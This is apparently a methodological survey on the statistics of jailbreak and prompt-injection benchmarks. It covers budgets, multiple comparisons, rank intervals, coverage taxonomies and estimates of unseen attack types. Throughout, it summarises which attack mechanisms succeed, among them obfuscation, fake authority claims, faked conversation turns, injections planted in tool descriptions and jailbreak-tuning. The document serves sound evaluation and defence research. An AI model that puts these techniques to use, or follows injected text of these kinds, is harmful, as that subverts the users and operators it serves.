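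He and colleagues dealt with unequal limits by counting every reply from the target model as a call and plotting each attack's success rate against the number of calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. A benchmark that reported only one of these limits would therefore have named a winner that depended on its choice of limit. The best limit for a comparison depends on the attacker. The five-call results are more relevant to someone who risks losing an account after a few suspicious requests, while someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no such limit.

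Calls to the target are easy to count, even for commercial models whose computation is hidden. This count leaves out the attacker's own computation. ReNeLLM needed only about four calls to the target per request on average, but it could call its attacker model several times before each one. He et al. report the two kinds of call separately and found no automated attack that was the most efficient in both. Their counts omit the length of the replies, the price of access and the work of writing a template by hand, and do not yet cover attacks that unfold over a conversation.

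## Ranking many methods from small samples

Ranking eight attack methods means comparing 28 pairs, and with that many comparisons some methods will probably appear to differ by chance. The method that comes first also tends to be overrated, because the top score usually includes some luck. If eight equally good methods each succeed half the time, the best score on a 50-scenario benchmark will be about seven to ten percentage points too high on average. Corrections for multiple comparisons can limit false differences but make real ones harder to detect.

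### Twenty-eight comparisons

With $k$ methods there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which is 28 for eight methods. If all eight have the same true success rate and testers compare each pair at the 5% level, an average of 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 pairs will appear to differ.

These false differences tend to come in groups, because a method with a lucky score appears in seven of the 28 pairs. If the scores are equally variable, the chance of at least one false difference is about 51%, compared with 76% if the 28 tests were independent. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calls the chance of any false positive the *family-wise error rate*.

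The simplest way to keep it below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 28 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0018. Holm's correction gives the same protection and is never stricter. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the $i$-th as significant if

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{0.05}{m-i+1},$$

stopping at the first failure. The smallest of 28 p-values must be below 0.05/28, the next below 0.05/27, and so on.

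The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee than Holm's correction. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false differences among those reported. It finds the largest $i$ for which $p_{(i)} \le 0.05\,i/m$ and counts the differences with that p-value or a smaller one as significant. This is reasonable for choosing which methods to test further, when a few mistakes do little harm, but Holm's correction is safer for a paper's main claim.

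Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven models on the same 250 attack prompts and found significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs. They did not correct for multiple comparisons because they considered the study exploratory. A two-proportion test on their published success rates reproduces the 14 significant differences and shows how each correction would change that count.

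| Rule | Pairs that differ, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 14 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 13 |
| Holm | 9 |

If the models were all equally vulnerable, only about one pair would appear to differ by chance, so most of the 14 differences are probably real. Nine remain significant after Holm's correction, because the tenth-smallest p-value, 0.0046, is above the limit of 0.0042. Six of these nine pairs involve Mistral-7B, which was far more vulnerable than the other models.

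### The cost in power

Kotawala accounts for multiple comparisons by putting the corrected threshold into the sample-size formula. For 28 pairs, the Bonferroni correction means an estimated difference must be 3.12 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to count as significant. Telling a 40% success rate from a 50% one then takes about 770 separate scenarios per method instead of 385. With only 385, the power for that pair would fall from 80% to 37%. Holm's correction loses less power when other pairs differ clearly, because its threshold relaxes after each significant result.

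Holm's correction works for any correlation between tests, so it can be stricter than necessary when all methods run on the same scenarios. Resampling the data can recover some of the lost power. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* points to corrections, such as Westfall–Young, that use the correlation in the data.

Researchers can also make fewer comparisons. A team that only wants to know whether its new method beats seven existing ones needs seven tests, which in the same example require about 610 scenarios per method. The team has to choose those seven comparisons before seeing the results. If it looks at all 28 pairs and reports the seven most interesting, it still has to correct for 28 comparisons.

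Even very large benchmarks can fail to separate models ranked next to each other. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant. A paired analysis of individual answers might have found more of the gaps significant, but Chandrahas had only the overall scores.

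### Why winners are overrated

Small samples exaggerate the gaps that reach significance. If two methods have true success rates of 40% and 50%, and each is tested on 50 separate scenarios, the observed gap must be about 19 points or more to be significant, although the true gap is 10. Significant results that favour the better method show an average gap of about 25 points. Just under 1% of all significant results favour the worse method.

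This exaggeration gets worse as power falls. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), a study of clinical trials, gives an average exaggeration of 2.9 times when power is 13%. Correcting for multiple comparisons lowers power, so it can make the exaggeration worse, as *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out. With the Bonferroni threshold for 28 pairs, the two methods would need an observed gap of about 31 points to reach significance, more than three times the true gap. The correction makes reported differences less likely to be false, but it makes their sizes even less reliable.

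Reporting the highest of several scores can overstate the winning method's success rate, even if no significance test is run. Suppose eight methods all have a true success rate of 50% and each is scored on 50 scenarios, giving a standard error of 7.1 points. If the scores are independent, the highest is on average 1.42 standard errors above the true rate, or about 60%. If the methods share scenarios and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls from about ten points to about seven, because an easy or hard set of scenarios moves all the scores together.

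Real methods are not all equally good, which usually makes the excess smaller. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the leading models' scores on 14 public benchmarks of ability were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The two benchmarks with 50 tasks had excesses of 3.07 and 3.86 points, two of the largest. Halving the excess takes about four times as many tasks.

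Xu and colleagues' method draws many random samples of tasks, each smaller than the full benchmark, and ranks the models again on each sample. It measures how far each sample's winner scores above its result on the full benchmark, then scales this excess to the full number of tasks to get a correction. They tested the method by choosing leaders on half the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it across the 14 benchmarks. An attack researcher can avoid the calculation by retesting the winning method on new scenarios and reporting only the second score.

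The same selection can happen within a single method when researchers try several variants and report the best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes also reporting the gap between the best variant's ASR and the average ASR, divided by the best. For variants that succeed 60%, 20% and 10% of the time, the average is 30% and the measure is 0.5. The 60% may be inflated if the researchers used the same scenarios to choose the variant and to measure its ASR.

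### Card and colleagues' 2020 study

Research on language technology had similar problems before jailbreak benchmarks existed. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) examined GLUE, a set of language tests on which researchers often claimed to beat the previous best system. On the three smallest accuracy tests, the average claimed improvement was well below the minimum detectable effect.

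| Test | Items | Minimum detectable effect | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |

Most of the papers making these claims reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues predicted each comparison's power from the other published comparisons. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power.

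They also simulated experiments in which people rate a system's output. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, usually had too little power unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommended calculating power before an experiment and enlarging or retiring tests that could no longer detect typical improvements.

### Rank confidence intervals

A table of methods sorted by ASR gives each method one position, even if the data are compatible with several. A *rank confidence interval* gives the range of positions a method could plausibly hold. *csranks* (2024), a guide to software for such intervals, describes how to build them from confidence intervals for the differences between pairs of methods. The pairwise intervals must be wide enough that, 95% of the time, all of them contain the true differences. If $a$ of the $k$ methods are clearly better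 than a given method and $b$ are clearly worse, its rank lies between $a+1$ and $k-b$. A method that clearly beats five of its seven rivals and is not clearly different from the other two ranks between first and third.

An interval for the rank of one method chosen in advance can be narrower than the intervals this procedure gives for all methods at once. But researchers usually single out a method because it ranked first, and then they need *simultaneous* intervals, which cover the true ranks of all the methods together.

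*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) used simultaneous intervals for this reason. The study examined attacks that retrain a model on harmful examples, and compared ten combinations of retraining and prompting. In jailbreak-tuning, the harmful examples also contain a jailbreak, so the model learns to comply when it sees that jailbreak again. An AI judge rated replies to 60 harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how useful the reply was. The study clustered standard errors by request because several variants of an attack used the same requests.

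Jailbreak-tuning with prompts that set the model's helpfulness against its safety training had the highest score on nearly every model. Its 95% confidence intervals for rank put it first among the methods tested against GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, in the top two against Claude 3 Haiku, and in the top three against Gemini 1.5 Flash. Another method could therefore be as good or better against the last two models.

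Sixty requests were enough for these conclusions because the differences were large. The leading method generally scored 0.8 or more, while retraining GPT-4o on harmful examples without a jailbreak gave about 0.35. The intervals account for the choice of requests but not for the choice of attack variants, and most methods had only three variants. Their 95% guarantee also holds only for large samples, as *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) notes about this general approach. The intervals also do not cover a change of judge or attempt limit, and changing either one reversed rankings in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues.

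Rank intervals can be wide even on a larger benchmark when the top scores are closer together. Xu and colleagues calculated 80% rank intervals for 173 entries on a coding benchmark with 500 tasks. The two entries tied for first place each had an interval from first to sixth, and the data were insufficient to order the 13 entries in the leading group.

### Five battles per cell

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested attacks on AI agents in 21 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each acted as attacker and as defender. In each battle, the attacker had up to 15 attempts and could learn from the defender's earlier replies. Each of the nine attacker–defender pairs fought five battles in every scenario, for a total of 945 battles across 189 pair-scenario cells.

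The attacker never succeeded in 148 of the 189 cells. This is weak evidence of safety because each cell had five attempts, and an attack with a true success rate of 45% would fail all five about 5% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate in each of these cells is therefore about 45%.

Comparisons between two cells are just as weak. In Fisher's exact test, the difference between 3 out of 5 and 0 out of 5 is not significant (p = 0.17), and the difference between 4 out of 5 and 0 out of 5 barely is (p = 0.048). Comparing every pair of defenders for each scenario and attacker would take 189 tests. None could be significant after Holm's correction, because even the most extreme result, 5 out of 5 against 0 out of 5, has a p-value of 0.008, which is too large.

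Jain and colleagues therefore collected more data where the first results showed large differences. One follow-up repeated three scenarios with all three attackers and 20 battles per cell. The table shows the defender with the highest initial failure rate in each scenario.

| Scenario | Defender | First 15 battles | Next 60 battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting another user's secret | Opus | 60% | 50% |
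| Rejecting a false claim of authority | Gemini | 53% | 43% |
| Refusing an unsafe home-automation action | GPT-5.4 | 13% | 7% |

All three rates fell, as expected after choosing the highest, although each drop is small enough to be due to chance. The main differences between defenders remained. Attackers obtained the secret in 30 of 60 battles against Opus, six against GPT-5.4 and three against Gemini.

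A second follow-up used only Opus as the attacker, with 60 battles per defender in three scenarios. It shows that a failure rate from five battles can also be far too low. In a scenario about meeting notes, GPT-5.4 failed in one of the first five battles against Opus but in 30 of 60 in the larger sample. The larger sample came from a later period, so changes to the models could have contributed to the difference.

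Because Jain and colleagues chose the follow-ups after seeing the first results, the new data are evidence of specific weaknesses but do not give a balanced picture of all 21 scenarios. They do not treat unequal rates in small cells as a general ranking of models, or zero successes as a guarantee of robustness. The overall order of Opus and GPT-5.4 depends on how success is defined. Under the main criterion, attackers won 25 of 315 battles against Opus and 30 against GPT-5.4. Under a broader criterion, which counts protected text anywhere in the output, the totals are 48 against Opus and 34 against GPT-5.4.

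### Testing whether two methods are equal

The difference between 25 and 30 successes is not significant (p = 0.57), but this does not show that Opus and GPT-5.4 are equally vulnerable. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes such a result as an absence of evidence for a difference, which can also occur when a real difference is too small for the sample to reveal. Testing fewer scenarios makes a real difference more likely to go undetected.

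An *equivalence test* can show that the difference between two methods is too small to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the procedure. Researchers first choose a margin based on the smallest difference they would care about. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference above the margin and one to reject a difference equally large in the other direction. If both are significant at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin.

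For two equally good methods tested on the same scenarios, 80% power requires about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,d}{m^2}$$

scenarios, where $m$ is the margin and $d$ is the share of scenarios on which the methods disagree. At 30% disagreement, this is 257 scenarios for a margin of 10 points and 1,028 for a margin of five. With 24 scenarios, the smallest margin that gives 80% power is about 33 points, so the invented benchmark could hardly ever establish a useful equivalence.

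Researchers should state the margin in advance, because almost any two methods are equivalent within a wide enough one. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of five points to compare all 28 pairs of eight models, and repeated the tests with margins of three and seven. Such care is not universal. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. (Singh's sample-size formula has 0.84 in place of 1.282, so it gives about 60% power when the true difference is zero, not the stated 80%.)

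In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers succeeded 1.6 percentage points more often against GPT-5.4 than against Opus. If all the battles were independent, the 90% confidence interval would run from −2.1 to 5.3 points, and the models would narrowly fail an equivalence test with a five-point margin. If the claim is about new scenarios of the same kind, the sample is the 21 scenarios, and the interval widens to run from −4.6 to 7.8 points.

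Even a successful equivalence test would apply only to the average across scenarios. In the first 15 battles of one scenario, Opus revealed the protected secret nine times and GPT-5.4 once. But in the first 15 of another, GPT-5.4 included a forbidden referral code in its replies to support tickets 13 times and Opus eight times.

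## How coverage of attack mechanisms is measured, and what gaps do to results

A benchmark's measured coverage can depend on which list of attack types is used. AgentDojo, for example, covers two of the 24 cells in one 2026 classification and four of the six classes in another. Gaps in coverage can change which model looks safest. When researchers moved an identical attack from a tool's output to the tool's description, 35 of 78 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking.

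### Categories, pairs and full combinations

To measure coverage, an analyst states which attacks the claim is about, divides them into categories, assigns each test to a category and counts the categories with at least one test. The first step matters most, because an attack left out of the stated set is never counted as a gap.

Suppose the claim concerns attacks that can reach an agent through four entry points, use six techniques and pursue five goals. There are then 15 single categories, 74 pairs such as one technique with one goal (4 × 6 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 5), and 120 full combinations (4 × 6 × 5).

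| What the benchmark has to cover | Number | Fewest tests that cover all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Single categories | 15 | 6 |
| Pairs | 74 | 30 |
| Full combinations | 120 | 120 |

Covering every pair takes at least 30 tests, because there are 30 technique-goal pairs and each test contains only one. Thirty tests are also enough. If the techniques are the rows of a grid and the goals are its columns, the designer can fill the squares with the four entry points in rotation, so that each technique and each goal is tested with all four.

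Such a design can reveal a weakness that depends on two properties, but it leaves 90 of the 120 full combinations untested. It also has very little power within a cell. An attack that works 30% of the time will fail a single test 70% of the time, and even then the cell counts as covered.

### The 24-cell audit

Iyer and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks built their grid from 932 research papers. They used a language model to extract every attack the papers mentioned, then merged different names for the same attack. One attack had 29 names. They ended up with 507 attack types, including 401 mentioned in the papers and 106 that they added from the wider security literature or by reasoning about possible threats.

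The rows of the grid are four attacker goals, and the columns are six kinds of defence an attack can get around. For example, obfuscation gets around input filters, and indirect injection the boundary between trusted and untrusted content. For each cell, the table gives the number of attack types and the benchmarks that test it. InjecAgent is a benchmark of injections planted in tool outputs.

| Attacker's aim | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images or audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
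|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (HarmBench, in part) | 108 (HarmBench) | 125 (HarmBench) | 53 (HarmBench, in part) | 0 | 13 |
| Control of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (InjecAgent, AgentDojo) | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (InjecAgent, AgentDojo) | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover three of the four aims and five of the six techniques, but only six of the 24 combinations, or cells. Excluding the two cells that HarmBench covers with fewer than five methods leaves four. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no cells. HarmBench shares no cells with the two agent benchmarks, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo fill the same two cells, contrary to Iyer and colleagues' statement that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common.

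Filling some of the empty cells requires new ways of measuring success. One published attack makes reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while their answers stay correct. A judge that checks only the answer would record this as a failed attack, although the operator pays for the extra computation. Attacks on model internals require access that a prompt benchmark does not provide.

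Two experts independently classified 115 attacks and chose the same grid cell for 86% of them. They agreed less often about information theft and service disruption, two of the rows with the largest gaps. A second language model reclassified 200 attacks and chose the same row as the first model for 94.5% of them and the same cell for 80.5%. These checks apply to the attack types, whereas the team placed the benchmarks in the grid by hand, using the benchmarks' documentation.

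High agreement shows that people can apply the grid consistently, but not that it is the right grid. The cell for stealing information through indirect injection contains none of the 507 attack types, yet InjecAgent alone has 544 test cases there. The coverage percentage also depends on whether cells or attack types are counted. The benchmarks cover six cells, a quarter of the grid, but those cells contain 409 of the 507 types, or 81%. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of types in a cell partly reflects how much attention researchers have paid to it. A benchmark can also cover a cell without testing every type in it. HarmBench's 18 methods can represent at most 5% of the 364 types in its four cells.

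These percentages would change if the columns were defined differently, but all six benchmarks would still lack tests of service disruption. The list of empty categories is therefore more informative than the 25% figure.

### Nine properties of a prompt injection

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classify an injection together with the user's task and the system it targets. The same sentence in a document can be an attack if the user asked for a summary, and a legitimate instruction if the user asked the agent to do what the document says. Their taxonomy has nine properties with two values each:

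- whether the system trusts the source of the text
- whether the attack is in one piece or split across several inputs
- whether the user can see it
- whether a person could read it without decoding
- whether it waits for a condition
- whether it changes the agent's memory or settings
- whether it concerns the topic of the user's task
- whether it changes the agent's choice of actions or only their content
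- whether it lets the user's task finish correctly

Nine two-valued properties give $2^9 = 512$ full combinations. They also form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of values, which makes 144 pairwise combinations. Nine existing benchmarks together miss 19 of these. Most of the gaps pair two less common values, such as hidden, conditional or split attacks. Of the 36 combinations that contain only such values, 15 are untested, compared with four of the other 108.

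More test cases would not necessarily fill these gaps. As few as six well-chosen attacks could cover all 144 pairs, if all the combinations are feasible. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public competition, has 208,095 distinct attacks, but they target one email assistant in four scenarios. Chang and colleagues labelled the four scenarios, not the individual attack texts. Those texts may differ in some of the nine properties, so the analysis could understate the collection's breadth.

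One experiment tested whether filling a coverage gap changes a result. It used 40 AgentDojo cases that had all failed against GPT-5.6-Luna. A language model rewrote each one to be conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded, with a wide 95% interval of about 9% to 32%. The exact paired test gives a p-value of 1.6%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rewriting changed three properties at once, including what the attacker wanted, so the experiment does not show which change mattered.

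### Mechanisms tried and mechanisms that succeed

A benchmark can include many attack mechanisms of which only a few succeed. The number tried is the relevant count for a claim that a model is robust, because failed attacks are the evidence of robustness. Someone collecting working attacks to train a defence needs to know how many mechanisms succeeded.

Damianakis and Psounis counted the attack mechanisms that had been tried. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Its six classes cover attacks that change the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason to comply, the situation in which the model evaluates the request, or the form of the reply. The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. A language model labelled 8,663 attack templates. On a sample of 300, its labels closely matched those of one of the researchers,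 who had not seen the model's labels when assigning their own.

Four agent benchmarks commonly used to test defences, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, each contain two to four of the six classes. The attackers in LLMail-Inject, who faced working defences, used a different mix. Obfuscation appears in 69% of a sample of their templates but in only 5% of templates from other sources. Text that imitates a trusted source appears in 76% and 35%, respectively. These percentages show what attackers tried, not what worked, since only about 2% of the submissions reached their goal.

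A later paper, *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), defines coverage as the share of techniques with at least one successful injection. Its attack method, AutoPI, has a language model write one injection for each sub-technique in PIAtlas and then rework those that fail. The table compares two versions of AutoPI with two other adaptive methods on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success rates are measured with equal compute, but the technique counts for the other two methods come from longer runs.

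| Attack method | Scenarios in which it succeeded | Techniques that succeeded, out of 34 | Average number of techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, working through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, reworking one strong template | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |

The method with the highest success rate relied on a narrow set of techniques. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful injections include a claim to some kind of authority. A model trained only on those injections might learn to resist claims of authority but few other techniques.

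A method with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique, so the last column compares random samples of 98 successes from each method. In these samples, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner falls from 9 techniques to 2.5. AutoPI had fewer successes than PIMiner before sampling, so its larger total does not come from a larger sample. Its lead shrinks because many of AutoPI's techniques are rare among its successes, and a sample of 98 often misses them.

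The scoring could also be circular, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list that the researchers use to score it. They therefore had another language model label every successful text, with the method that produced it hidden. They also compared the texts using embeddings, which are numerical representations of text that do not depend on the list. With one embedding model, AutoPI's successes were about as varied as PIMiner's, and with another, PIMiner's were more varied. AutoPI's were more varied with both models when the comparison left out scenarios that a standard template could already break.

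On IPI Arena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios, the lead in techniques reversed, with PIMiner ahead of AutoPI. Sets of eight successful injections contained an average of 16.9 different techniques for PIMiner and 8.8 for AutoPI. Small samples favour PIMiner because its injections combine about five techniques each, while AutoPI's combine fewer than two. A successful injection that combines five techniques counts as covering all five, even if only one of them made it work.

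Coverage by success also depends on the target. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant model, AutoPI succeeded with only nine of the 34 techniques. Those nine came from six successful scenarios and were labelled under a stricter rule. A technique without a success may never have been tried, because AutoPI stops at its first success in each scenario and may not reach techniques late in its list. A report should give the number of attempts and successes for each technique.

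### Coverage measured inside the model

Another approach measures coverage by the model's internal activity instead of a list of attack types. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 harmful prompts and recorded its hidden states, the numbers it computes in its middle layers. They reduced these to the 64 directions along which the states varied most. A test set covers a direction if at least one prompt in the set activates that direction strongly enough. Three of RACC's six measures count single directions or levels of activation, and the other three count combinations, including the 2,016 possible pairs of directions.

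Older coverage measures count individual neurons and can rise even when the added tests are irrelevant. Adding harmless prompts to a set of harmful ones raised neuron coverage by about 22% on average, but RACC by less than 1%. Adding successful jailbreaks raised RACC by 7.7%, only slightly more than the 5.8% from adding ordinary harmful requests.

RACC does not require a list of attack types, but it depends on the 100 prompts that define the directions. Wei and colleagues chose these prompts to represent categories of harm, so RACC measures the variety of harmful content more directly than the variety of mechanisms. It also requires access to a model's hidden states, and the main experiments used three open models with about seven billion parameters each. A tester who finds a gap learns that some direction is inactive, which is harder to act on than knowing that a category such as encoded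 text is missing.

### The same attack through a different entry point

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, measured what happens when a benchmark leaves out one entry point. They tested 13 models on AgentDojo's four suites with an attacker-controlled tool. They put the same malicious text either in the tool's output, as most agent benchmarks do, or in its description, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. The user's task, the attacker's goal and the test for success were the same in both conditions.

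| Target model | Success through tool output | Success through tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |

Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two entry points. About half would change order if the two rankings were unrelated, so a model's rank on one entry point was almost useless for predicting its rank on the other.

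Some of these reversals could be due to chance. If two models are nearly tied under one condition, a few different outcomes can swap them. In the published results, 18 of the 35 reversed pairs differ by at least 10 points in both conditions, and ten of those 18 involve Gemini-3-Flash. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1, only 16 of the remaining 55 pairs reverse, or 29%. The study gives strong evidence that some comparisons reverse, but the 45% figure depends heavily on which models it included.

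Sakib and colleagues also tested whether the effect of the entry point differs by model. They fitted two logistic regressions to all 6,830 attempts, one with an interaction between model and entry point and one without. Including the interaction improved the fit by 1036.4, on a scale where chance alone would exceed 21 only 5% of the time. An appendix gives 1351.5 with 26 degrees of freedom for the same comparison, but 13 models and two entry points allow only 12, the number in the main text. The test treats attempts that share a task as independent. Correcting for this would lower the statistic, but the statistic would have to fall about fiftyfold before the interaction stopped being significant.

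Testing only tool outputs understated the higher of each model's two success rates by an average of 9.1 points. The median was 1.4 points and the maximum 65.8, so the average mostly reflects a few models. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the average falls to 2.1 points, and some of that remaining gap is probably noise, because the higher of two imprecise rates tends to be an overestimate.

For many of the models, the more dangerous entry point was the same across suites. Sakib and colleagues used results from three suites to predict which entry point would be worse in the fourth. They were right in 40 of 52 cases, or 76.9%, counting three ties as cases in which tool output was worse. The 95% interval, from resampling whole models, is 59.6% to 92.3%. With ties counted the same way, always guessing tool output would have been right in 34 cases, or 65%, so results from the other suites improved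 the prediction only modestly. Using the predicted entry point raised the measured success rate by 6.6 points over testing tool outputs alone, with an interval from −1.5 to 18.2.

The gap also affects conclusions about defences. On three models in the Banking suite, repeating the user's request after each tool call reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 18.1% to 10.4%. Attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 51.1% of the time without the defence and 54.6% with it. A benchmark limited to tool outputs would have shown the defence reducing successful attacks by over 40%, but would not have included the route that worked about half the time.

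The main experiment used one template for the malicious text and two entry points, so other texts might produce different reversals. In a small repeat outside AgentDojo, Gemini-3-Flash was again far more vulnerable through descriptions and GPT-4.1 through outputs. Llama-3.3-70B changed from being more vulnerable through outputs to being more vulnerable through descriptions, with attack success rates of 25% through outputs and 75% through descriptions. The entry point where a model is more vulnerable can therefore depend on the tasks and the software around the model.

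### How many mechanisms are enough

The required number of mechanisms depends on whether the claim is about the average attack or the worst one.

If a claim is about the average attack, researchers can treat the tested mechanisms as a sample and use the same arithmetic as for target models. In the invented benchmark, which has four mechanisms, if method A's lead over method B has a standard deviation of 20 points across mechanisms, the average lead must exceed about 32 points to be significant in a t-test. With 10 or 20 mechanisms, the threshold is the same as with 10 or 20 models. If the claim is about a fixed list of mechanisms and the benchmark includes all of them, the choice of mechanisms adds no sampling error.

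Adding more mechanisms doesn't determine how to weight them in an average, and equal weights are rarely realistic. Suppose attacks on some model succeed 40% of the time with obfuscation and 10% without it. If 69% of attacks use obfuscation, as in LLMail-Inject, the overall success rate is 30.7%. The rate falls to 11.5% if only 5% use it, as in the templates from other sources that Damianakis and Psounis labelled.

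For the worst attack, what matters is the mechanism with the highest success rate. If $r_c$ is the success rate of the best attack that uses mechanism $c$, $\mathcal{C}$ is the full set of mechanisms and $S$ is the set that the benchmark tests, then

$$\max_{c \in S} r_c \le \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} r_c.$$

The left side is the risk a benchmark can find, and the right side is the real risk. Leaving out a mechanism either makes a model look safer than it is or leaves the result unchanged. In the study by Sakib and colleagues, only two of the 13 models had attack success rates below 10% through tool outputs, and both had rates above 10% through tool descriptions. One of them, Gemini-3-Flash, was the second safest model against attacks through tool outputs and the most vulnerable to attacks through tool descriptions.

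Choosing mechanisms at random does little to prevent this. Suppose only one of PIAtlas's 34 techniques defeats a model. A benchmark with 10 randomly chosen techniques will miss it 71% of the time, and a 95% chance of including it requires 33 techniques. If three techniques work, a 95% chance of including at least one requires 21. A claim about the worst attack therefore requires testing nearly the whole list, and it covers only attacks on that list.

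A benchmark also needs to test each mechanism thoroughly. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to a single technique, faking conversation turns, it succeeded in 64%. The unrestricted attacker probably did worse because it used too few of its attempts on the technique that worked best.

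## What can be inferred about attacks and successes that were not observed

A model that resists every attack in a benchmark may still be vulnerable to a mechanism that the benchmark left out, to an attack that failed only by chance, or to repeated attempts. Testers can estimate each of these risks, but each estimate needs its own calculation and data. For example, a random sample of 24 cases has a 29% chance of missing a mechanism that accounts for 5% of attacks. If all 24 attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 11.7%.

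### The chance of missing a mechanism

Suppose a mechanism accounts for a share $w$ of all attacks and testers draw $n$ attacks at random. Each draw misses the mechanism with probability $1-w$, so all of them miss it with probability

$$(1-w)^n.$$

| Share of attacks | Chance that 24 cases miss it | Cases needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 14 |
| 10% | 8% | 29 |
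| 5% | 29% | 59 |
| 1% | 79% | 299 |

A small sample will often miss several rare mechanisms. If ten mechanisms each account for 5% of attacks, a sample of 24 will miss about three of them on average.

A benchmark can include an attack mechanism without testers ever seeing it work. If the mechanism accounts for 5% of attacks and succeeds 20% of the time, only 1% of random cases will reveal the weakness, and testers need 299 cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

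An attack type's share also depends on where the attacks come from. In the data of Damianakis and Psounis, obfuscation makes up 69% of the competition entries but only 5% of the templates from other sources. A random sample of 24 competition entries would almost never miss it, while a random sample of 24 of those templates would miss it 29% of the time.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The formula requires $w$, which nobody knows for a mechanism that nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, avoids this problem by using only the sample. It estimates the *missing mass*, the total probability of all the types that the sample has not yet shown, as

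$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once.

This works because $f_1/n$ is the probability that a case removed at random was the only one of its type, meaning that its type does not appear among the other $n-1$ cases. On average, $f_1/n$ therefore equals the missing mass of a sample of $n-1$ cases, which is slightly larger than that of $n$ cases.

Suppose a company draws 24 attacks at random from its logs and sorts them into nine types, which appear 7, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Four types appear once, so the estimated missing mass is 4/24, or 17%. About one in six further attacks from the same source should be of a type not in the sample.

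A related formula from ecology, due to Anne Chao, estimates how many types there are. If $S$ is the number seen and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice, the estimate is

$$\hat S = S+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=9+\frac{23}{24}\cdot\frac{16}{4}\approx 12.8.$$

About four types therefore remain unseen. This is an estimate of the minimum, because a sample of 24 is too small to distinguish a few rare types from many extremely rare ones.

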